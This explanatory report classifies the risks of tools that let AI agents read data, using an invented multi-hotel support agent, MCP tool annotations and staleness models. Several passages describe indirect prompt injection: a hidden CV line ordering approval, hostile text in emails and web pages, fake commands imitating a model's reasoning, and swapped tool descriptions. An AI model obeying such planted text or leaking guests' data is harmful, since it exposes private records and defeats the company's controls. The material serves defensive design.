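# Risk classes for tools that give AI agents access to data, and the controls each class requires

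## How an AI agent reads data through tools

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on the results. A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text; it cannot look up a booking or open a mailbox. A tool is a function that the agent can call by name, with arguments. The software then adds the function's result to the model's input as text. The word "agent" has no settled definition, but this one is close to the working description in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. The brief describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user.

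Some of an AI agent's tools take actions, such as sending a message, writing a file or moving money, while others only read data. A read-only tool can still return outdated data, expose private data, give one customer's records to another, or bring in text that a stranger wrote to mislead the model. Some products nevertheless treat read-only tools as safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that makes read-only calls in Visual Studio Code without asking and requires the user's approval for all others.

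### A support agent for several hotels

Take an invented company that manages several hotels for different owners. Its support agent answers guests who write in and front-desk staff who need something looked up, and it has six tools. The first five change nothing in any system, yet each can do harm:

- `get_exchange_rate` looks up a currency rate, and a stored rate that has since moved puts a wrong price in the reply to a guest.
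- `search_web` finds public pages, any of which may contain text that its author wrote to steer the agent.
- `read_guest_profile` fetches a guest's contact details, passport number and past stays, which the agent may then repeat to someone with no right to them.
- `get_reservations` queries one database that holds the bookings of every hotel, so a missing filter shows one hotel's guests to another hotel.
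- `read_inbox` opens the support mailbox, where private correspondence sits beside messages from complete strangers, so a single call can both expose secrets and bring in hostile instructions.

The sixth tool, `send_email`, does act on the world. It can carry out of the company anything that the other five brought in.

### One tool call from start to finish

A receptionist at one of the hotels, the Harbour, asks the agent who is arriving on Friday. The developer has already supplied a definition of each tool, and the one for reservations might look like this:

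```json
{
  "name": "get_reservations",
  "description": "Returns one hotel's reservations for one arrival date.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "hotel_id": { "type": "string" },
      "arrival_date": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["hotel_id", "arrival_date"]
  }
}
```

The schema lists the arguments and their types. The model uses the description to work out when the tool applies. A real description should be longer than this one. Anthropic's *Define tools*, written for developers who use the company's Claude models, recommends at least three or four sentences because the description affects a tool's performance more than anything else. The model reads all of this as text and never receives the code of the function behind it. The words "one hotel's reservations" do not limit what that function can do.

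The software sends the definitions and the receptionist's question to the model. The model replies in ordinary tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes), structured so that the software can recognise a request for a tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this process. Here the request names `get_reservations` and gives "harbour" as the hotel and "2026-12-11" as the date.

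The receptionist typed neither value, so the model inferred the date from "Friday" and the hotel from what the conversation revealed about the person asking. When a value is missing, a model may ask for it or guess. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a Claude model that has a weather tool and is asked only "What's the weather?" might fill in New York, and less capable models are more likely to do so. The schema does not catch such a guess, because "New York" and the identifier of the wrong hotel are both valid strings.

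Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code receives the model's request and either runs it or refuses. This is the first point at which an ordinary program, which persuasive text cannot sway, can check the call.

If the code goes ahead, it passes the arguments to a server that sits in front of the reservations database. The server logs in with a credential, a password or token that the model normally never sees, and builds a query:

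```sql
SELECT guest_name, room, notes FROM reservations
WHERE hotel_id = 'harbour' AND arrival_date = '2026-12-11'
```

In a simple set-up, the database checks the server's credential and receives no information about the receptionist. If the company gave the server a single credential that works for every hotel, the database would also return data for any other hotel whose identifier appeared in the query. The only thing keeping each hotel's data separate would be a query condition whose value came from the model.

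The database returns the matching rows to the server, which passes them to the software. The software appends them to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model either requests another call, which repeats the loop, or writes its answer. The model's context is all the text it sees when it chooses its next step, including instructions, user messages and tool results. Rows stay in the context after the model has used them, unless the software removes them. If the query had also fetched passport numbers that nobody asked for, they would still be there three steps later, when the agent drafts an email to a guest.

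Some tools bypass the developer's code. Anthropic runs its web search tool on its own machines and says it usually passes the results to the model before the developer's application receives anything. A hotel company that used such a tool for `search_web` could not inspect a page before the model read it.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that servers use to offer tools to agents. It saves developers much of the work of connecting each tool to each agent by hand. By July 2026, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

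Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application that runs the agent; it holds the conversation, manages permissions and enforces the security policy. A server offers tools. A client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. The hotel company's support application would be a host with perhaps four clients: one for a currency server, one for a search server, one for the booking system with its guest profiles and reservations, and one for the mail server, which provides both `read_inbox` and `send_email`.

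To list a server's tools, a client sends the request `tools/list` and gets back names, descriptions and schemas much like the one above. To use a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to depend on the caller's authorisation, so the mail server could offer a caller `read_inbox` but not `send_email`. Servers must validate the arguments and control access. They may also attach annotations about how a tool behaves, for instance that it only reads data, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

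Since the July version the protocol has been stateless, meaning that each request is handled independently of earlier ones. A server can no longer assume that a connection belongs to the Harbour because an earlier request on it did. To link one call to the next, the server returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. Model Context Protocol advises servers with authenticated callers to check the caller's right to the identifier on every call. This check matters because a model can pass the wrong identifier.

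The host keeps the full conversation, and no server should be able to read all of it or see into another server, so the currency server does not receive guest profiles by default. However, the host combines the servers' results in one context. That context includes a passport number, an exchange rate and a stranger's email, and the model can copy from any of them into the arguments of its next call.

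### Instructions and data in one channel

Before each step, the software turns the conversation into what Costa and colleagues call "a single prompt string". The string contains the developer's standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's question and everything the tools have returned. Markers separate these parts and assign each one a role, such as system, user or tool. Anthropic's interface places a tool result in its own block inside a message with the role "user". The markers help, but they are part of the same string as the text they mark, and the model has no separate input for instructions. According to Google's *Focus on Agents*, reliably distinguishing the user's commands from information from elsewhere is a primary security challenge for agents.

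Telephone engineers once had a similar problem. In the 1960s AT&T's network carried voices and switching commands on the same path, so a caller who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could call for free. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness lasted until a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, carried the commands on a separate channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, argues that a language model can't separate commands from data in this way, because its usefulness depends on letting incoming text change what it does. For example, a guest's message asking the hotel for a twin room is data, but it is also a request that the agent should probably act on, and an agent that ignored every request in its mailbox would be no use for support.

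In prompt injection, someone exploits the shared channel by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV that orders the model to approve it for interview. For the hotels, the line would arrive in an email to the support address or on a page that `search_web` returns.

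Attacks of this kind are indirect because the user is honest and the hostile text comes from a third party. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes them from direct injection, in which the user is the attacker. Tools that read data mostly create a risk of indirect injection. "Jailbreaking" usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies, though people also use the word loosely for all of these attacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes injection from jailbreaking because an injection may have different aims, such as stealing data or misusing a tool.

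SQL injection is a comparable attack on databases, in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form. Developers prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine cannot execute the input. David C argues that current models have no equivalent protection, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far, and that there may never be a complete fix.

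*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) supports this with experiments on the models themselves. The researchers trained classifiers on models' internal activity to estimate which role a model assigns to each piece of text, then changed the role markers. In one conversation, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as its reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as the user's words. This shows that the model was identifying the passages by their style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

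Developers train models to resist this. Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions inside tool results, and advises putting outside content only there. Such training has an effect. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed it in at most 2% of attempts. But when the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, every model obeyed it in at least 56% of attempts. The newest of those models belonged to the GPT-5 family, which has since been superseded, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The gap between them is still a reason to regard a model's resistance as a tendency that a determined attacker can probe rather than as a barrier.

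### Who may see the data, and who could have written it

Confidentiality and trustworthiness are separate properties of data, though discussions of data security often confuse them. Confidentiality concerns who may see the data, which is either public or private. Trustworthiness, which security researchers call integrity, concerns who could have written the data, and its source is either trusted or untrusted. The word "internal" blurs the difference because it suggests that data is both secret and reliable. A password-protected mailbox, for example, is private, but its contents are untrusted because anyone who knows the address can write to it, however strictly reading is restricted.

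| Tool | Who may see the data | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| `get_exchange_rate` | Anyone (public) | The rate provider (trusted, if the company trusts the provider) |
| `search_web` | Anyone (public) | Anyone (untrusted) |
| `read_guest_profile` | Staff who serve the guest (private) | Staff, plus the guest in free-text fields (partly untrusted) |
| `get_reservations` | Staff of the hotel concerned (private) | The booking system, plus guests in their notes (partly untrusted) |
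| `read_inbox` | The support team (private) | Colleagues and strangers alike (partly untrusted) |

Costa and colleagues use simpler cases, in which a search of a corporate database returns confidential, trusted data and a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data. The hotel's own database is harder to classify because it contains text written by guests. If a guest types "arriving late, please hold the room" into a booking form, the agent will later read that text from a company system, and the form would also accept an injected instruction.

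Access to private data and exposure to untrusted text can each cause harm without the other. An agent can leak private data without an attacker being involved. Google gives the example of an agent emailing the wrong "Mike". Untrusted text can do damage even when no data is secret. For example, a page with a false notice that the airport is closed could lead the agent to give a guest bad advice.

Software can record both answers as labels attached to each piece of data, and the labels stay with the data as it moves. In Kolluri and colleagues' scheme, anything derived from mixed sources takes the stricter label on each question. A summary of a private guest profile and an untrusted web page is therefore both private and untrusted. The same rule applies to lists of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may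 read a text that draws on both.

These labels describe what a tool returns, but a call also sends data. `search_web` sends its search terms outside the company. If the agent searches for a guest's name together with a medical condition, the company discloses the condition to the search engine's operator, even if every page returned is public.

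## How data tools are sorted into risk classes

No standards body has settled how to classify the tools that agents use. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) held a workshop on the question, where about 140 experts came up with seven ways to do it. One could sort tools by what they do, what they can access, how much harm they could cause, how reliably they work, what form they take, how easily someone can monitor them, or how much freedom the agent has in using them. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (August 2025) does not choose between them, and some participants wanted to combine several.

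### Read or write

Most published schemes start from whether a tool only reads or can also change something. One of NIST's examples combines this with the setting in which the agent works:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Answering from a fixed set of documents | Using one application through its interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
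| **Untrusted environment** | Deep research on the open web | Browser use | Control of a whole computer |

The hotel company's `search_web` and `read_inbox` tools belong in the bottom-left cell. The other three reading tools belong in the top-left cell, if we ignore the text that guests type into their bookings. A currency rate and a passport number therefore fall in the same cell. NIST invites people to add finer grades of write permission and trust, but does not mention grades of reading.

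MCP has its own vocabulary, which matters more in practice because client software can act on it. A server's author can attach four hints to each tool, each of them true or false. Model Context Protocol gives an example of what a client might do with each one:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
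| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or systems | True | Check the result for untrusted content |

If the tool's author attaches no hints, the client should assume by default that the tool can change things, destroy things and reach outside systems. The meaning of "outside" varies, and may be beyond the company's network or beyond a single machine.

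None of the four hints indicates that a tool reads private data. An honest developer would mark `read_guest_profile` as read-only and closed to the outside world, which is the safest combination, and a client might then run it without asking anyone. Several proposals would extend the set of hints, including one for a `secretHint` and a draft on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI. The reviewing group's charter, published by Model Context Protocol, lists six open proposals and still gives only the original four hints as the existing set.

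Other schemes rank tools in tiers of increasing risk. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and a company's applications that sorts tools into three tiers. Low-risk tools typically only read data or make trivially reversible changes, medium-risk tools make bounded changes, and high-risk tools include destructive writes and bulk exports. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses five tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. When its software detects an attack, it removes the highest tier still allowed, and after repeated attacks the agent can only read.

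For the hotels, that last setting would block `send_email` but leave the guest profiles and the mailbox accessible. This makes sense against an attacker who needs the agent to email the data out. It helps much less if the attacker is the person the agent is answering, because the reply can contain the data.

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) pay more attention to tools that read data in *Agent-Sentry*. They separate tools that act from tools that retrieve, then divide the retrieval tools by who controls the content. In an email program, `get_contacts` and `get_drafts` are trusted, while `read_emails` and `read_attachments` are untrusted. This division identifies the tools through which an injection can arrive, but not the ones that return secrets. `get_contacts` is trusted, for example, even though a contact list is as private as an inbox.

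### Adding the sensitivity of the data

Some schemes account for what a tool reads. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses five levels. Read-only tools with no side effects are at level 1, but access to sensitive data raises a tool to level 3, alongside tools that make persistent writes. The drawback of a single scale is that a tool's level doesn't show what kind of risk it poses. A tool that reads medical notes may need redaction, but redaction would not reduce the risk from a tool that overwrites files.

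*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) avoids this by separately recording the type of action, the kind of sensitive data involved, and whether the action affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own environment. Reading a bank record, for example, is recorded as both a read and an access to financial data.

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* classifies whole AI systems at the university rather than single tools. Its lowest tier covers read-only systems that handle only low-risk data. It also names a primary risk for each of three kinds of deployment and lists suitable controls. For a personal assistant, the primary risk is data leaving the university, and the controls include training and a list of approved tools. For an agent inside a department's workflow, the primary risk is the agent taking privileged actions at scale, which calls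 for narrow credentials and human review. Pairing one main risk with suitable controls also works for tools.

### The case for treating reads as low risk

Every extra check on reading stops some legitimate work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read.

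In Shavit's audit, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools before the agent starts, then writes a plan that lists which tools the task needs, what arguments they may take, and which steps must come first. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan. An injected instruction cannot widen the plan, because the planner never receives tool results. But the plans are often too narrow, and the full audit blocked at least one call in 31.1% of the tasks that contained no attack. In one of three runs, 32 of the 73 legitimate calls it flagged were simple lookups.

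Shavit therefore sorted the benchmark's 69 tools by hand. Forty-four were local reads, which look up the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, travel plans or bank data. One, `get_webpage`, was an external read, since the address it requests can itself carry data out. The remaining 24 were writes or outward actions. Local reads then skipped the audit, while all other calls still went through it. These are the results on 76 tasks that Shavit had kept apart for testing:

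| Audit | Attacks that succeeded at the harmful step | Attack-free tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Tools and arguments only | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments only, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Full, including the order of steps | 2.0% | 31.1% |
| Full, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 23.2% |
| Full, local reads and `get_webpage` exempt | 5.8% | 17.5% |

Exempting local reads made the audit much less of a nuisance and did not raise attack success. Also exempting `get_webpage` increased attack success, which is good evidence that external reads need a check.

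The unchanged attack figures show less than they appear to, though, because Shavit defined the harmful step as the first malicious call that is not a local read, so letting local reads through could hardly alter the result. Measured from the first malicious call of any kind, attack success under the full audit rose from 3.3% to 11.4%. Shavit reports both figures and argues that an injected read, such as a search of the mailbox, does no damage until the agent sends or changes something. In the test tasks, only two of the successful attacks had no harmful write or outward call on record, which supports this argument. Shavit acknowledges that an attack that leaked data through reads alone would evade the scheme.

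All these figures come from replaying the logs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, all 20 attacks failed even without a defence, so the percentages apply to an agent that was easier to mislead than newer ones.

Whether a read is harmless also depends on whose data the agent reads. In AgentDojo, local reads return the user's own data to that user, so a read alone reveals only what the user is entitled to know. The hotel agent answers many people and reads data about many others. If it looks up the wrong guest and includes the result in its reply, it discloses that guest's data without a write or an attacker. Unlike a deleted booking, which the company can restore from a backup, a passport number that another guest has seen can't be made private again.

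Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, makes a related objection to a framework from Amazon Web Services. The framework's lowest level, "No Agency", covers read-only work that a person starts. Huang argues that a read-only agent still chooses what to search for and how to combine the results, so it can learn a lot from records that individually reveal little. Huang's example is a read-only fraud-detection agent, with an alert if one session accesses more than 50,000 customer records. However, Huang's own risk score gives reading the lowest value and does not include the sensitivity of the data.

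Exempting reads from checks is therefore reasonable for a personal assistant whose user owns everything it can look up, but it is a poor default for a support agent.

### Four classes by primary risk

The four classes below sort tools that read data by the main thing that can go wrong with each. They use distinctions from the published schemes but are not a standard.

| Class | What the tool reads | Primary risk | Main controls |
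|---|---|---|---|
| Public-data tool | Information anyone may see | Staleness: the result is no longer true when the agent uses it | Timestamps, age limits, a fresh lookup before anything important |
| Private-data tool | Information only some people may see | Leakage to someone with no right to it | Scoped authorisation (permission limited to named data, operations, purpose and time), output redaction |
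| Shared-store tool | A database with several tenants' data | Tenant boundary failure: one customer receives another's data | A tenant filter that the server or database enforces from a verified identity |
| Untrusted-content tool | Text an outsider could have written | Prompt injection | Content isolation (keeping the text away from the step that decides on actions), checks on outward actions |

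Whether a tool belongs in the private-data class depends on who may see the data, a criterion with precedents in Stanford and Yan. Whether it belongs in the untrusted-content class depends on who could have written the data, which has precedents in NIST, MCP's `openWorldHint` and Agent-Sentry.

A shared-store tool is usually a private-data tool as well, but it needs its own class because the usual controls on private data can all work while the tenant boundary fails. For example, the Harbour's receptionist is allowed to read arrivals, and the software may correctly remove the passport numbers, but a query without a hotel filter will still return another hotel's guests. Zhu and colleagues list cross-tenant access as a separate threat and require the server to establish the tenant itself rather than rely on an identifier the client supplies.

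Staleness has the least support in the published schemes. NIST's reliability heading comes closest, since it includes whether the tool itself is reliable. This report gives staleness its own class because it is the main risk left when data isn't secret and strangers can't edit it.

The classes are not ranked, and a tool can have risks besides its primary one. A list of free rooms, for example, can go out of date just as a currency rate can. A tool that belongs to several classes needs the controls for each.

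### Sorting the hotel company's tools

Four yes/no questions are enough to place a tool:

1. Could it return anything that some people may not see? If yes, it is a private-data tool. If no, it is a public-data tool.
2. Does the store behind it hold data from more than one tenant, meaning more than one customer or organisation? If yes, it is a shared-store tool.
3. Could an outsider have written any of the text it returns? If yes, it is an untrusted-content tool.
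4. Can a call carry data out of the system? If yes, the call is an outward action and needs its own check, whatever the tool returns.

Each tool should be assessed on all four questions, because a yes to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the cautious choice is yes, which is consistent with MCP's defaults.

| Tool | 1. Restricted data? | 2. Several tenants? | 3. Outsiders' text? | 4. Carries data out? | Result |
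|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_exchange_rate` | No | No | No | Barely: currency codes only | Public-data |
| `search_web` | No | No | Yes | Yes: the search terms | Public-data, untrusted-content; outward action |
| `read_guest_profile` | Yes | No, if each hotel keeps its own profiles | Yes: free-text fields | No | Private-data, untrusted-content |
| `get_reservations` | Yes | Yes | Yes: guests' notes | No | Private-data, shared-store, untrusted-content |
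| `read_inbox` | Yes | Yes: one mailbox serves every hotel | Yes | No | Private-data, shared-store, untrusted-content |
| `send_email` | Returns only a receipt | – | – | Yes | Outward action |

The mailbox is easy to misclassify because people do not usually think of a mailbox as a shared database. This one holds letters from every hotel's guests, so a search for "late arrival" could return messages from all of them.

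Four of the five reading tools are also untrusted-content tools. The class is still useful even though it includes most of them, because whether a tool belongs to it depends on how the developer designs the tool. If `get_reservations` returned only room numbers and dates, it would return no text written by outsiders and would not be in the class. Adding the guests' names would put it back, because guests type those themselves. Asking the third question about each field and dropping the fields that the task does not need often helps.

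### When the class depends on the arguments

Calls to the same tool can be harmless or dangerous, depending on their arguments. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) therefore assigns risk tiers to individual calls. Its system runs a small local model that hands difficult steps to a larger one, and the risk tier is one of the signals it uses to decide when to hand off a step.

| Tier | Kind of call | Example |
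|---|---|---|
| R0 | Read-only | Search for events within a date range |
| R1 | Reversible change with little impact | Draft an email without sending it |
| R2 | Visible to outsiders, or affecting money or privacy | Send an email to an external recipient |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Delete a file permanently |

A call's tier depends on how far its effects reach and whether they can be reversed. A narrow read is R0, but broader arguments can move a call to the same tool up to R2 or R3. Younesi describes the tiers as research annotations, and the experiment did not show that they help. When the system handed over the same number of steps, it completed 82.7% of the tasks both with and without the risk signals, and the difference in risky errors was one step out of 52.

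Distinguishing between calls is still useful for data access. Zhu and colleagues also rate bulk exports as high-risk, although an export only reads data. However, they store the tier in the tool's description, so a tool that handles both single lookups and exports has the same tier for both. A developer can split such a tool in two or have code work out the tier for each call. The MCP group reviewing annotations also has on its agenda whether software should evaluate some of them at run time.

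In the hotel example, `get_reservations` requires one hotel and one date, so a correct server returns at most one day's arrivals at one hotel. If the developer made the hotel optional and added an end date, a single call could fetch ten years of guests from every hotel. Arguments can also move a tool out of a class. For example, `search_web` returns text that anyone can publish, but a version limited to the airport's own website would not.

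A sensible rule is to classify a tool by the riskiest call its server will accept. The developer can assign a less strict class to narrower calls if code outside the model enforces the limit. An instruction in the tool's description to use short date ranges does not count, because the model may not follow it.

### Who assigns the class

The server's author knows best what a tool does, but the host has to trust the author's description. When MCP's designers discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, they made every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. An author can therefore mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. Model Context Protocol advises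 anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off environment.

Many server authors supply no annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) tested 400 locally run servers drawn at random from MCP's official registry, of which 195 started and responded correctly. Those 195 offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. The share was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so a survey of well-known servers overstates how common annotations are. Authors seem to annotate everything or nothing, since 72 servers had annotations on all their tools and 122 had none.

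Some of the hints that do exist are wrong. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 41 hosts and software kits for building agents. In 5.4% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the tool's author had declared it read-only or non-destructive and the server did not ask for confirmation. The figure is at least 10.6% when it includes destructive tools that the first search missed. Not all of these are clear errors, because the models that labelled the tools sometimes counted a reversible action as destructive.

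Correct hints often have no effect either. In 39 of the 41 hosts and kits, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the software either asked the user regardless or never asked. Most users don't impose a limit themselves. According to Model Context Protocol, about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, and a read-only mode doesn't restrict reads of private data. These measurements all concern changes to data. No equivalent figure exists for private data, because MCP has no hint for it that anyone could check for accuracy.

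A company can instead classify the tools itself, perhaps with a model's help. A tool's name and description make it fairly easy to tell whether the tool reads or writes. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) used a model to label 3,264 tools as read, write or administer. An independent rater agreed with the model's labels for 82% of a sample of 150 tools, and 20 of the 27 disagreements were between write and administer.

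Data sensitivity is harder to classify. Yan had three people label 120 tools, and they agreed closely. Yan then tested a Claude model on 100 tools it had not seen, many of them ambiguous. The model matched the human consensus on the main action for 90.0% of the tools and on effects beyond the user's own environment for 86.9%. On data sensitivity, which decides whether a tool belongs in the private-data class, it matched for only 77.8%.

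Descriptions are a better guide to where a tool's text comes from. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested a system that predicts a tool's external data sources from its description alone, and reviewers who read the source code judged the predictions correct for 93.7% of tools. Reading the code made these reviewers less inclined to accept the system's risk labels, because descriptions often state only a tool's purpose.

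A tool's description may also be untrue. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't believe everything you read* that MCP does not enforce consistency between a tool's documentation and its code. The mismatch can be accidental. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) mentions documentation drift, in which a developer changes the code and forgets to update the documentation.

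A tool's risk class can become wrong if the tool changes after it is classified. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an attacker who replaces the description of a server's file-reading tool weeks after a security team approved the server. It suggests storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved definition and comparing it with the tool's later definition. Lin and colleagues' software makes a similar comparison before each call. These comparisons detect a changed description but not a change in the code behind it, so a company also needs to review a tool's class whenever the server has a new version.

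The hotel company would do best to keep its own list of risk classes, based on the data behind each tool. The description of `get_reservations` leaves out the fact that a single database holds every hotel's bookings, but the company's staff know this.

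## Public data and the risk of stale answers

The main risk of a public-data tool is a stale result, one that was true when someone stored or read it but is no longer true when the agent uses it. This can happen without an attacker.

Suppose that at 09:00 a guest in Japan asks the Harbour what a room would cost in yen. The agent calls `get_exchange_rate`, works out a price, and waits for the front desk to confirm that the room is free. The desk replies at 15:00 and the agent emails the quote. The rate behind that quote could be stale for four reasons:

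- The provider may publish only one rate a day, so even the 09:00 call returned yesterday's figure.
- A cache, which keeps copies of earlier answers to save time, may have answered in the provider's place. Search engines also store copies of web pages.
- The agent may have reused the 09:00 result at 15:00 because it was still in the context.
- The rate may move after the agent sends the quote and before the guest pays.

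Calling the tool again at 15:00 reliably fixes only one problem, the agent's reuse of the old result. The new call might return the same cached copy or the same daily figure, and the data could still change after the call.

*HTTP Caching* (2022), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a stored web response as fresh if a cache can reuse it without checking with the original server. A fresh copy can therefore still be wrong. If the original server is unavailable, a cache might also reuse a copy that is no longer fresh.

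### How quickly a copy goes stale

A copy's age is the time since the system last checked it against the source. Its time-to-live (TTL) is the maximum age at which the system will use it without checking again. If the system fetches a rate at 09:00 and gives it a TTL of six hours, the copy expires at 15:00.

If a value changes at random, at an average rate of r changes a day, the chance that a copy of age t is stale is:

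1 − exp(−rt)

The term exp(−rt) is the chance that the value hasn't changed during time t. If the system refreshes the copy at a regular interval T, a question that arrives at a random moment is equally likely to find a copy of any age from zero to T. Averaging over those ages gives the expected share of stale answers:

1 − (1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT)

For a value that changes once a day on average, the results are:

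| Refresh interval | Chance of staleness just before a refresh | Average share of stale answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | 2% |
| 6 hours | 22% | 12% |
| 1 day | 63% | 37% |
| 1 week | 99.9% | 86% |

The average stale share depends only on rT, the expected number of changes between two refreshes. When rT is small, the average is about rT/2, so refreshing twice as often roughly halves the errors. The company would need to refresh this value about every two and a half hours to keep its average stale share at 5%.

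The formulas assume that changes are independent and occur at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). They also assume that a value never changes back, that each refresh returns the true value immediately, and that questions arrive evenly over time. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina checked their analysis of refresh policies against data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. According to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), the Poisson process is still the most standard assumption in research on when to revisit web pages.

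Real changes are less regular. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a finding that most web pages change between 5 am and 5 pm on US weekdays. If all seven of a page's weekly changes fell within those 60 hours, a six-hour refresh would leave about 28% of answers stale during that time, instead of 12%. An average over the whole week would understate how often anyone who asks during those hours gets a stale answer.

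The company also has to decide what counts as a change. An exchange rate can move every second, so almost any copy is stale in the strictest sense. If a movement of less than half a percent makes no difference to a room price, only larger movements should count toward r.

### Refresh schedules and the age of the cache

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested refresh schedules on an agent that answered questions about a simulated company's software licences. The simulation recorded every change in order, so the researchers could work out the correct answer for any moment. An answer counted as a freshness error if it was wrong when the question was asked but would have been right when the system last read the data. An answer that was wrong at both times counted as a reasoning error.

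The system refreshed licence assignments and user status daily, prices weekly, and contract terms every 30 days. For comparison, the researchers also ran it with a cache that it built once and never refreshed. Each setting had the same 180 questions:

| Freshness errors | Cache built 1 day earlier | Cache built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | 7 | 4 |
| No refresh | 7 | 45 |

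With scheduled refresh, the four weeks since the company first built the cache made no difference, because the system had replaced most of its contents. Without refresh, overall accuracy at 28 days fell from 65.0% to 36.7%.

All four errors in the refreshed 28-day cache involved prices. Contract terms were much older, at 29 days, but caused no errors because contracts rarely changed. User status and licence assignments caused no errors with a daily refresh and 25 without one. This fits the formula, which depends only on the product of the interval and the rate of change. Singh and colleagues recommend setting TTLs from measured rates of change rather than from how important the data seems.

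The simulation used one model and one kind of business, and the researchers set some rates of change by judgement, so the error counts do not predict how common staleness is in real companies. However, the difference between 4 and 45 errors is too large to be chance.

### Old and current versions side by side

Refreshing a source does not prevent stale answers if the agent also keeps the old version. Some agents save facts in a searchable memory, and a search by similarity does not rank the newer of two versions higher because it is newer. For example, a sentence that names a cyclist's former team matches the question "Which team does he ride for?" just as closely as one that names his current team.

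*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on 468 facts about real people and organisations that had changed at least once. Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the top results by date put the current version first for 92.5%, but did not reliably improve the final answers. One of the two models that read the sorted results fell from 55.8% correct to 32.9%, because the results still included the old versions.

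Murshed then compared two methods that returned the same statement first for every question. One kept the older versions further down the results, and the other deleted them. The same model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with the older versions present and 98.3% without them. When Murshed showed the year beside each statement, the model scored 98.3% with both methods.

Dates helped less in an earlier test. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave models the current date and the date of each document's last change, and told them to prefer the newest information. Outdated passages alongside current ones still lowered performance by at least 20%. The models date from 2024, and the passages came from Wikipedia. A page's last edit date is a poor guide to when a particular sentence on it was true, which may explain some of the difference.

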